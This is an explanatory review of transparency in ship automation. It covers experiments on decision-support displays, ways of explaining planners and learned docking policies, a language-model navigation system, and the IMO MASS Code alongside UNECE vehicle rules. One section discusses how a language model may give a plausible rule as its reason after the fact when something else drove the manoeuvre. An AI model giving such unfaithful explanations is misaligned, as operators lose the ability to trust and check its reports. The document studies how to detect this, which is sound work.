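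Reading explanations could also slow people down. Some earlier experiments found longer decision times, but the more recent ones with the vehicle task generally found shorter times. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (2023), people normally took longer over high-risk decisions, but a more transparent display removed that delay. It did not make their decisions more accurate, and they spent less effort checking the automation.

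The researchers count the reduced checking as a benefit, which it is if the display lets people confirm good advice at a glance. On a ship, though, it could also mean that officers have stopped comparing the advice with the radar. Decision times alone don't show which has happened.

A transparent display doesn't replace an earlier warning, either. *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* compared people who had 25 seconds to decide with people who had 12. Those with less time were less accurate and reported a higher workload. Transparency improved accuracy overall but didn't offset the effects of the shorter time limit.

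The most serious risk is that explanations make people trust a system when they shouldn't. In two of the earlier vehicle experiments, transparency made people better at telling good advice from bad but also more inclined to agree with whatever the system recommended. In a third, by Bhaskara and colleagues, transparency made people reject bad advice less often and made them worse at telling it from good advice. The experiment with icons found no change in how often people rejected bad advice. People may take an explanation as evidence without checking it.

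But giving participants reasons made them less complacent in Wright and colleagues' first experiment, and some of the experiments in van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir's review found that people rejected more bad proposals when systems were more transparent. So transparency doesn't always lead to overtrust, but the evidence doesn't support relying on it to prevent overtrust.

One obvious remedy is for the system to show how confident it is. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, roughly half of the students could see whether the Recommender was "somewhat" or "highly" confident in its advice. When it was only somewhat confident, these students rejected more of the bad advice but also more of the good advice, with no net benefit. McGuirl and Sarter had found something similar with pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Information about the system's confidence made the pilots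 less likely to follow its advice blindly, but many disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low, including when it was right.

A low-confidence warning may still be useful at sea. If the supervisor responds by slowing down and looking out of the window, a false warning may delay the ship by only a few minutes. Students who rejected the Recommender's choice, however, had to take the other vehicle, so their extra caution led directly to mistakes.

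A display could also encourage people to consider an alternative. Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, explore contrastive explanations, which show why a ship's system chose one manoeuvre and not another. An officer who expected the ship to slow down could see why it was turning instead.

A more drastic option is to show the information without a recommendation, so that people have to form their own view. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues compared people who received a recommendation with people who didn't. Those without one seemed to study the extra information more closely, but they made slower and less accurate decisions. The extra information improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it. Removing the recommendation therefore seems to do more harm than good. The experiment doesn't show whether a navigator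 would do better if the recommendation appeared half a minute later, leaving time to look at the traffic first.

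## Does the display show the real reasons for the system's actions?

The students in Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset's experiment thought software had plotted the routes on their charts, but a navigator had drawn them, and nothing on the screen showed this. On a real ship, a display might likewise show a sensible reason for a turn, even if that reason had little to do with how the software chose the turn.

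Designers can make the display show the real reasons more easily with some kinds of software than with others. A planner compares possible tracks and picks the one with the best score, so the display can use the same scores. A learned policy is a formula, found by trial and error, that turns sensor readings directly into rudder or thruster commands. It may contain no plan to display, so designers have to reconstruct the reasons for its commands afterwards.

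### A planner that scores its options

The planner behind the contrastive explanations that Jose and colleagues developed works in five steps:

1. It creates candidate tracks by adding a fixed change of course or speed to what the autopilot would otherwise do.
2. It simulates where each candidate would take the ship, and predicts where the other ships will go.
3. It gives each candidate seven costs, which cover collision risk, the collision regulations, departures from the planned course and speed, and changes from the previous course and speed.
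4. It adds up the costs and chooses the candidate with the lowest total.
5. It follows that track for five seconds, then starts again.

To explain its choice, the software compares the chosen track with the original route and with one alternative, such as a turn to port. In each comparison, it finds the criterion on which the chosen track has the largest advantage. It then converts that criterion into terms an officer would recognise, such as a passing distance or a rule number, and inserts them into a ready-made sentence.

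The reason on the screen therefore comes from the calculation that selected the track, but it can still leave out something important. Here is an invented example with four costs:

| Cost | Hold course | Turn 30° to starboard | Turn 60° to starboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | 60 | 14 | 4 |
| Breaking the rules | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned course | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Changing the present course | 0 | 4 | 9 |
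| Total | 70 | 24 | 25 |

The planner chooses the 30-degree turn. Its biggest improvement over holding course is in collision risk, so the display would give the larger passing distance as the reason, which is a fair summary.

Compared with the 60-degree turn, the biggest improvement given in the explanation is that the ship stays closer to its planned course. This is also true, but the explanation leaves out the larger turn's much lower collision risk because the method lists only criteria on which the chosen track did better. An officer would want to know that the chosen track carries more risk in exchange for a shorter detour. The explanation also omits the penalty for changing course, without which the planner would have chosen the 60-degree turn. A display could fix both problems by adding the strongest argument against the chosen track.

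A rule number on the display refers to the programmer's interpretation of that rule, and an experienced officer may interpret it differently. Zhang and colleagues point out that the collision regulations use terms such as "safe distance" without defining them in numbers, so programmers have to supply the numbers. One method they review uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. It combines distance, speed and manoeuvrability into an "avoidance degree", such as "strongly avoid" or "slightly adjust".

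Timing can also make an accurate explanation misleading. Jose and colleagues' software simulates the encounter in advance and explains the first manoeuvre it predicts the planner will make, which gives the supervisor time to read the explanation. But if another ship then moves unexpectedly, the planner may choose a different manoeuvre from the one the supervisor read about.

### A policy that learned to dock

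Researchers at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology have spent several years trying to explain a learned policy that docks a simulated vessel in Trondheim harbour. *Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) describes the policy. It receives nine numbers, including the vessel's distance from the berth, its heading error, its velocity, and the distance and direction to the nearest obstacle. A neural network with two layers of 400 units turns these into five commands: the force and angle of each of two stern thrusters, and the force of a sideways thruster at the bow.

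The network learned this skill through reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. It received rewards for approaching and lining up with the berth, and penalties for getting close to obstacles or touching them. After about 6 million steps, it could dock from up to 400 metres away. The training didn't include the collision regulations.

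The network calculates the next set of commands without comparing routes, so there are no rejected alternatives to display. The rewards shaped the network only during training, and it doesn't calculate them when it docks, so it is misleading to say that the vessel slowed down to avoid a penalty for hitting the quay. If the training went slightly wrong, the network may slow down for some other reason.

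A designer can still display a predicted track by running the policy in a simulator and drawing where the vessel goes. The track shows what the policy will probably do, but not why.

### Copying the policy with a tree

Gjærum and her colleagues approximated the network with a linear model tree. The tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the vessel is less than 50 metres from the berth. Each series of results leads to a "leaf" containing a simple equation for each command. While the network steers, the tree calculates its own version of the commands from the same nine numbers.

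The explanation comes from the equation. Each input x has a weight w, and its share of the command is

share = wx / (sum of the sizes of all the wx terms)

Suppose distance from the berth contributes +30 to a thruster's force, speed contributes −15 and heading contributes +5. The sizes add up to 50, so the shares are 60%, −30% and 10%. The operator can see that distance is the main reason for the thrust and that speed reduces it.

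These shares describe the tree, but the network does the steering. *Machine learning in robotics*, Gjærum's doctoral thesis, acknowledges that the explanation is only as valid as the match between the tree and the network. The first tree, described in *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022), had 681 leaves, and its commands differed from the network's by an average of about 8 to 9% of each control's range. For a later tree, the researchers fixed the order of the questions, starting with the vessel's position and heading relative to the berth, then obstacles, then speed. This tree had only 312 leaves, and its average difference was between 1.3 and 2.2%.

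Some errors were much larger than those averages. For one stern thruster, the later tree's angle was wrong by 2.5 degrees on average, but the standard deviation of the error was about 7 degrees. Small errors in several thrusters can also add up to a large error in the total force on the vessel.

The researchers also tested the first tree by letting it steer. It usually docked successfully, hitting something about 3% more often than the network did. The tree and the network behaved most differently in runs where the network failed. This is a serious weakness because operators most need a correct explanation in those runs. But Gjærum and colleagues suggest that a large disagreement between the two could trigger an alarm. This may be the tree's most practical use, since the operator wouldn't have to interpret any shares.

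The shares also leave out the questions that led to the leaf, because they come only from the leaf's equation. If the vessel comes within 50 metres of the berth and the tree switches to another equation, crossing that line may be the real reason for the new command, but it won't appear in the explanation. If the equation is just a constant, there are no shares.

Gjærum and colleagues note that a good enough tree could replace the network. The shares would then describe the software that steers. But the network docked better than any of the trees.

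### Shapley values and "what if" explanations

Shapley values come from game theory, which uses them to divide a team's winnings fairly among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the command is the winnings. Suppose a network commands 50 kilonewtons of reverse thrust when given both the vessel's speed and its distance from the quay, 20 when given only the speed, 10 when given only the distance, and none when given neither. Speed adds 20 if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. Distance adds 10 if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values add up to the command of 50.

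This method examines the network itself, so it doesn't depend on a copy being accurate. But the network always needs nine numbers, so the software can't leave one out and has to substitute values from other situations. This can create combinations that are physically impossible. For example, the inputs might place the vessel 5 metres from the berth and 100 metres from the nearest obstacle, even though the berth is at the quay and the quay is an obstacle. The network's training included no such situation, so its response is weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

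Shapley values also take a lot of computing. With nine inputs there are 512 combinations of known and unknown inputs, and most need several substitute values. Practical versions use approximations, but Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas still describe the method as very demanding. A master's thesis, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for the docking of a marine vessel* (2023), used Shapley values and a related method, LIME, to show how each input affected each command. It concludes that researchers still have to work out how to use this in practice.

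A third method shows what would have to be different for the policy to act differently. *Real-Time Counterfactual Explanations For Robotic Systems With Multiple Continuous Outputs* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) uses the tree to search for a similar situation that should lead to a clearly different command. The software then gives that situation to the network and records the network's command. An explanation might be that the vessel would have gone astern if it had been 3 metres closer to the quay. Because the tree is used only to find the situation and the command comes from the network, the stated command is correct even if the tree is slightly wrong.

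The search can also produce impossible situations, although designers can rule some of them out by adding physical constraints. Even when the situation is possible, the operator learns about only one nearby case. The vessel might also have gone astern if it had been moving slightly faster, and the operator wouldn't know that.

With the trees, "what if" explanations for docking took 0.036 seconds on average to compute, so computing time is no obstacle. Reading the shares takes longer, because nine inputs and five commands make 45 of them, and some change abruptly when the tree moves to another leaf. Gjærum and colleagues proposed combining the shares into four for operators: distance to the berth, speed, obstacles and heading. An operator could probably read four bars in a few seconds but might easily misread them. A large share for speed means that speed strongly influenced the command, not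 that the vessel is going fast. The bars also don't show what the vessel will do next. They would be more useful to a developer who is looking for faults in a simulator and has no time pressure.

### Reasons from a language model

Language models can give reasons in ordinary sentences, which are much easier to read than shares. *Navigation-GPT* (2025) describes software that combines a language model with tools for assessing risk and avoiding obstacles. In a simulated head-on encounter, the software identified the situation after 99 seconds and turned to starboard, as the collision regulations require. It completed the manoeuvre after 460 seconds and returned to its route after 750.

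An explanation that cited the head-on rule would fit this manoeuvre whether or not the rule produced it. The model might have applied the rule, or it might have turned to starboard because most of its training examples did. Or another part of the software might have chosen the turn, with the model supplying a suitable rule afterwards. The track and the explanation would be the same in each case, so a successful run can't show which of these happened.

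Researchers could test whether the displayed reasons are real by changing a rule in a simulator. For example, they could tell the model that ships meeting head-on must turn to port instead of starboard. If it still turned to starboard and cited the new rule, its explanation would be false. If it turned to port, this would be evidence that the rule affects the manoeuvre, but researchers would have to repeat the test in other kinds of encounter.

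A correct rule doesn't guarantee a good manoeuvre either. In another of the head-on simulations, meant as an emergency, the other ship held its course and the two passed 0.16 miles (about 300 metres) apart, less than the 0.5-mile minimum set in the Swedish decision support study.

A language model is safer as an interpreter for a planner than for a learned policy. Jose and colleagues suggest that conversational AI could let supervisors ask about other manoeuvres. A supervisor might ask what would happen if the ship slowed down. The model could turn the question into a candidate track for the planner to score, and the software could then check any distance or rule in the model's answer against the planner's results. A learned policy would provide no scores to check against, and the model might confidently present a poor reconstruction of the policy's reasons.

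### Few tests with navigators

Most of these ideas have not reached the people who would use them. A systematic search for research on AI decision transparency in shipping found only 22 relevant papers published between 2012 and September 2023. Thirteen dealt with design strategies, eight with visual displays and four with technology, with some overlap. None measured how its proposals affected operators' situation awareness. Van de Merwe's experiment with 34 navigators and the later test by Madsen and colleagues have begun to test whether displays help people, but neither tested whether people could recognise a false reason.

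Jose and colleagues ran a newer test in 2026 with four experienced deck officers. Each watched videos of four encounters involving a small, fast boat and decided whether to accept the planner's manoeuvre. They could pause and rewind, so the test didn't measure how quickly they could decide. Afterwards they rated the explanations from 0 to 10.

The officers generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that they had enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre, or that the explanations would help them react quickly. One officer paid little attention to the explanation in the first encounter because the track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

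All four officers accepted the planner's manoeuvre in the first two encounters. In the third, with two ships approaching head-on, three of them declined it. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose a manoeuvre that broke one of the rules. The planner could not communicate with other ships, so explaining its costs could not have answered that objection. Their refusal is a good sign, because it suggests the officers were still thinking for themselves.

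The test had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show that explanations improved their decisions. Jose and colleagues also warn that the officers may have liked the display partly because it was new. All the explanations came from the planner's own costs, so the officers had no false ones to detect. Gjærum and colleagues say users should evaluate their docking display, but they don't report such a test.

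### Checking predictions and checking reasons

An operator can check a predicted action by watching the ship. If the display shows that the ship will turn 30 degrees in two minutes and pass another ship at 1.0 mile, the operator can see whether it does. A displayed reason is harder to check because several reasons can fit the same action.

Suppose a ship turns to starboard with a ferry crossing from the right and a shoal straight ahead. The display gives the ferry as the reason, but the software was responding to the shoal. Because the turn is correct, the operator has no reason to doubt the display. The next day the ship meets a ferry in deep water, and the operator trusts the software to turn, but it doesn't.

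To test the displayed reason, a developer would have to remove the ferry and see whether the ship still turned. This is impossible at sea but can be done in a simulator. With a planner, the developer only needs to remove the ferry from the calculation and score the tracks again. With a learned policy, the developer can change the inputs and record the new commands, provided the changed situation is physically possible. Developers should do this for many encounters before they let a display show reasons, because operators have no practical way to do it themselves.

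When the officer is in the loop, a false reason does less harm if the officer can check the facts it refers to. An officer who reads that a ferry is crossing from starboard can look for the ferry, confirm that the ship has to give way and approve the turn. The decision is sound even if the software chose the turn for another reason. Reasons shown to navigators should therefore refer to things they can see or measure, such as a ship, a distance or a depth. The officer shouldn't conclude from one good reason that the next proposal will be equally good.

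A supervisor who is out of the loop relies more heavily on the displayed reasons, because they help predict what the system will do while the supervisor is looking elsewhere. This is another argument for showing the predicted track first. The software should also keep comparing that track with the ship's actual movement. If the ship turns late, or the passing distance isn't growing as forecast, the software can raise an alarm without identifying the cause. This comparison won't catch a danger the system has missed, since the ship may follow a bad prediction exactly. A long record of correct predictions in ordinary traffic is also weak evidence that the predictions will be correct in a rare emergency.

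If the system uses a planner, the display can also show the main reason for the plan and the strongest argument against it. If the system uses a learned policy, the display should label any reason as a reconstruction and omit reasons that developers have not tested. A designer could also have a planner score the policy's predicted track. The supervisor would then know whether the track was safe by the planner's standards, but not why the policy produced it.

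## What do the rules for ships and cars require?

The first international safety code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026, but governments don't have to apply it. Under the code, a ship's software should be explainable, but designers can largely decide what the operator sees on the screen. Carmakers already work under binding rules, which differ sharply depending on whether the driver has to keep watching the road.

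### Which ships the code covers

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships that come under SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, and to the remote operation centres that control them. It excludes passenger ships, warships and high-speed cargo craft, so it would not have applied to the Royal Majesty or the Manawanui even if they had been autonomous. IMO also invites governments to apply the code as far as practicable to autonomous ships under 500 gross tonnage.

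The code applies to a cargo ship only if the ship has autonomous or remotely operated technology that adds to or replaces the work of a crew on board. The ship's national authority must also decide that the existing rules are impracticable or insufficient, so advanced automation alone doesn't bring a ship under the code.

It is less clear whether a decision support system would count. IMO calls equipment autonomous if it can determine a "control action" without human intervention, and a control action can be acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. These are the four stages that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described. Read literally, the definition includes software that analyses traffic by itself but leaves the decision to an officer. National authorities will have to judge such cases and may disagree.

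### Prescriptive rules and goals

The code has three parts. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026) describes the first two as prescriptive and the third as goal-based. Part I is an introduction. Part II sets out principles for every ship under the code, on subjects such as human oversight, software and alerts. Part III covers specific functions, such as navigation and remote operation, and a national authority can waive chapters a ship doesn't need.

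Part III sets out a goal, then functional requirements under it, then a more specific "expected performance" for the designer to meet. In the navigation chapter, for example, the goal is safe navigation. One functional requirement is that people can override the navigation system from any place where they can control navigation. The expected performance is that the override should be simple to operate, independent of the system it controls, and immediate.

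These labels are a poor guide to how specific a provision is. Both parts use "should" throughout, and some of the vaguest wording is in the prescriptive part. Under its one-sentence section on human-centred design (9.2), designers should take account of users' characteristics, competence, tasks and working environment. The section on transparency in system design is also one sentence, and an inspector could not use either section to reject a particular screen. But the goal-based part includes an expected performance that the present control location be clearly indicated, which an inspector can check by looking.

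### What the operator should be able to find out

The section on human oversight (8.7) covers everyone responsible for managing the ship's operation, on board or ashore. They should be able to understand the system's outputs, verify its decisions "as appropriate", and override it. They should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to become aware of the situation and take responsibility. The chapter on software adds that the information should be accurate, timely and unambiguous, and that operators should be able to check the system's performance at any time.

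| What the operator needs to know | What the code specifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | The control location, shown ashore and on board | Whether a person or software is steering |
| The next action | An alert to the master if the ship has to depart from its voyage plan | How early, and for how small a departure |
| The reasons | Access to the system's information and analysis "as necessary" | Which reasons to show, and in what form |
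| The system's limits | An alert if a critical system is about to exceed the conditions it was designed for | How much warning to give |
| The fallback | Notice when the ship enters a fallback state and while it stays there | Whether to show beforehand which state it would choose |
| How urgent a problem is | A way to compare the urgency of several alerts | Whether to show the time left |

The requirement in the first row would not have helped the Manawanui, because a panel could have correctly shown that control was on the bridge without telling the officer that the autopilot was on. The code's section on modes of operation (8.6) comes closer. It requires the ship's documents to identify which functions are autonomous or remotely operated, which people or software perform and supervise them, and where those people are, and to describe how and when the ship changes from one mode to another.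 But these documents are for approving the ship and training its operators. No provision specifically requires a screen to show whether software or a person is steering at that moment, although an authority could demand this under the general wording on "sufficient information".

The provisions on limits are stronger. An autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within the conditions it was designed for, which IMO calls its "operational design domain". Van de Merwe left open whether the supervisor or the system should detect this, and the code assigns it to the system. If one system leaves its domain but the ship as a whole can still operate safely, the ship is in a "degraded state". If the whole ship leaves its permitted operating conditions, it should enter a fallback state that its designers chose and assessed in advance (8.4). These provisions don't help if the system fails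 to notice its own error.

The code treats the software's next action differently in voyage planning and collision avoidance. The software can't use a new or changed voyage plan until the master has checked and approved it, so the master remains in the loop for planning even if the ship otherwise navigates by itself. To avoid a collision, the software should act in good time and follow the collision regulations, but it doesn't have to wait for approval or announce each turn beforehand. The alert for departing from the voyage plan might cover an avoiding turn. A master in busy waters will probably learn to ignore this alert if designers apply it to every small detour, but if some detours don't trigger it, a supervisor may not know about a turn until the ship's heading changes.

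The chapter on alerts (13) deals more directly with operators who handle several ships. They should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to a colleague at another workstation. Where practicable, one situation should produce only one alert, with enough information for the operator to understand the consequences and decide what to do. Under the chapter on remote operations (18), operators should also know the state of the communication link, and two locations should never be able to control the same ship at once.

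These requirements vary very little with whether the operator decides on each manoeuvre or supervises the system. IMO divides navigation into voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Each function can have its own mode, but the mode only describes whether the function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether anyone is on board. The code has no separate lists of information for the two kinds of operator, although their needs differ considerably. Designers have to work out the differences, and the national authority has to judge whether they have done it well.

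One provision also sets too high a standard for supervisors. Under section 8.7.2, the people responsible should "always be able and prepared" to take over autonomous functions without risk to the outcome. Somebody who is busy with another ship can't meet that standard, and masters remembered needing about three minutes to understand the situation in an emergency. The fallback states are more realistic because they allow for an operator who isn't ready.

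### The master stays responsible

Every ship under the code has a human master who is responsible for its safe operation in every mode of operation. The master may work ashore, but has to be on board if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, as long as only one is responsible at a time. A master who takes over should first have enough time to understand the situation and become familiar with the ship and the remote operation centre.

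Under the code, the master should receive alerts at all times and have the means to intervene. This gives a master ashore some direct information, whereas the Royal Majesty's master relied heavily on what his officers told him. But a master can still be responsible for a turn that software chose and nobody reviewed. The ship's systems should store data for at least 30 days, in enough detail for investigators of such cases to reconstruct remote operations and automated decisions.

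There is no fixed limit on how many ships one master or operator may have. If a centre approved for one ship adds a second, the authority may have to review the approval, and the company's documents should make it possible to evaluate the operators' workload. How much a master can delegate is also unsettled. IMO reports that the Committee saw no need at this stage for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks. One government wanted the preamble to stress liability, including possible strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for ships with more autonomy, but the adopted preamble doesn't mention liability.

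### From a voluntary code to a mandatory one

The voluntary period, which IMO calls the experience-building phase, lets countries try out the code before it becomes mandatory (IMO, 2026). The Maritime Safety Committee ran out of time to plan this phase in May 2026, so it left the work for its next session, scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). Decisions on what countries will have to report, and in what form, therefore depend on that meeting.

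IMO plans to develop the mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The Committee kept the 2030 target for adoption, although its working group accepted that the date might have to change.

The Committee also postponed Saudi Arabia's proposal to add human-automation interaction to the code, deciding to consider it during the experience-building phase. The Cook Islands complained that the code did not take enough account of the human element, and asked what would happen to the many seafarers who might need other work. The code currently has many general provisions on human oversight but little detail on how a person and the software interact.

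### A driver who must watch and one who may look away

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) maintains regulations that countries use to approve new vehicles. Two of them roughly match the two ways of working with a navigation system, in the loop and out of the loop.

UN Regulation No. 171 covers systems that help a driver with steering and speed for long periods. It has been in force since 22 September 2024, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Its introduction says the driver is responsible for the vehicle at all times and must permanently monitor the surroundings and the system (UNECE, 2024), so the driver can't look away just because there are no warnings.

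UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system does the driving. It allows speeds of up to 130 km/h on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original limit was 60 km/h. The car has to manage every situation, including failures, without waiting for the driver. The driver may use the car's screens for other activities and can take control at any time.

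When the car needs the driver to take over, it issues a "transition demand". It must immediately suspend anything on its screens that is unrelated to driving, such as a film, which helps the driver notice the demand. The system must also control equipment such as the windscreen wipers, demister and lights to help the driver take over. If the driver doesn't take control during the transition phase, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which may end with it stopping in its lane or at the side of the road.

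UNECE distinguishes problems by how early the car can know about them.

- *Planned events* are known in advance, such as the exit from a motorway. The car can prepare the driver for these.
- *Unplanned events* are likely but not known in advance, such as roadworks, bad weather or a load falling from a lorry. They also lead to a transition demand.
- An *imminent collision risk* is one that the car can't avoid by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared. The car responds with an emergency manoeuvre of its own.

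The last category shows why the driver can't be the backup for sudden dangers. A car at 130 km/h travels about 36 metres a second. Braking at 5 metres per second squared, it needs

v² / 2a = 36² / 10 ≈ 130 metres

to stop. If a stationary obstacle appears closer than that, the car would reach it in less than four seconds without braking. In the 24 seconds or so that the interrupted students needed even with arrows, the car would travel nearly 900 metres.

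The rules for cars divide the work more clearly than the rules for ships. The lane-keeping system must keep control until the driver takes over, and must make the car as safe as it can if the driver never does. The MASS Code also requires fallback states, but the people responsible are still expected to be ready at any moment. Ship designers have a harder task, though, because a minimum risk manoeuvre that is sensible on a motorway may have no equivalent in a narrow channel with a strong current.

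The override also differs between cars and ships. A driver can override a lane-keeping system with a control that takes priority over it, such as the steering wheel. When the Manawanui's officer moved the thruster controls, the autopilot stayed in command. A ship could meet the code's requirement for a simple, immediate override with a separate button, but that wouldn't help an officer who didn't know the autopilot was on.

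Regulation 171 is harder to place in either mode. It makes the driver responsible for everything, as if fully in the loop, but the car keeps steering if the driver briefly does nothing, so the driver is already supervising steering and speed. Proposals from April 2026 would go further. One, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), would allow cars travelling at up to 130 km/h on motorway-like roads to skip the usual requests to put hands on the wheel. Another, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself away from motorways, and would strengthen the monitoring of drivers who stop paying attention. The Council of the EU listed changes to Regulations 157 and 171 for possible adoption in June 2026.

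If the driver no longer has to hold the wheel or start each manoeuvre, permanent monitoring becomes the kind of passive task that people do badly. Stronger warnings may regain the attention of a driver who has looked away, but they are less effective when the driver is looking at the road and thinking about something else.

### A new regulation for driverless vehicles

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted rules for vehicles that do all the driving themselves, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new UN Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses and lorries, among other vehicles, so it is much broader than the lane-keeping regulation. The forum also adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation.

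These rules rely on a "safety case", a documented argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. The proposal for the global text, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, and to keep monitoring and reporting after the vehicles go on sale. Manufacturers therefore have more freedom over the design but must produce more evidence that it is safe. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but described them as the start of an evolving framework, not final proof that the technology works.

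### Should the rules be more specific?

There are good reasons to give ship designers goals instead of detailed instructions. Few ships operate without a crew, and nobody has tested the layered displays through a whole watch. If IMO had made one of those layouts compulsory, companies might have had to keep it even if later experiments showed it to be poor. Ships vary more than cars on a motorway, so no single warning time would suit both a small ferry and a loaded tanker. Some delegations also worried about creating barriers to new technology while people are still learning how to use it.

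The new driving regulations follow a similar logic. A lane-keeping system does one fairly uniform job on one kind of road, so UNECE could write detailed rules for it. The new regulations had to cover buses in cities as well as cars on motorways, so a safety case was more practical.

However, words like "ample" and "sufficient" give a company and an inspector little basis for resolving a disagreement. Two countries could approve very different screens for the same kind of ship, and an operator who supervised both ships would have to remember which ship used which screen. Vague rules also require more expertise from inspectors than specific ones do, so some countries may struggle to assess a complicated design. The IMO has recorded concerns that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships.

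The Royal Majesty case shows another weakness of rules that state only a goal. The makers of the ship's GPS receiver and autopilot each left it to the other to deal with invalid data, yet both could have claimed to support the goal of accurate information. If someone had thought to write a specific rule requiring the autopilot to check the validity marker, it would have exposed the gap.

Countries may also add their own detail to general rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) presents the new driving rules as a way to avoid fragmented national approaches. But a GlobalAutoRegs (2026) session report on the drafts records a delegate describing a national regulation that builds on the global draft and adds more detailed provisions. Manufacturers may therefore still face different rules in different countries.

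On balance, IMO was right to leave the layout of the screen open, but it could have been more specific in places. A display should always show whether a person or software is steering, since operators need this on every kind of ship and an inspector can check it in seconds. "Ample time" could also be made testable without setting one number for all ships. The company would state how long its operators need to take over and how long the ship needs to respond, then demonstrate both with real operators who had been busy with something else. The code already provides for remote operators to help validate the system in realistic scenarios, so this would be a modest addition. The experience-building phase is a good opportunity to collect those times, if the reporting form has space for them.
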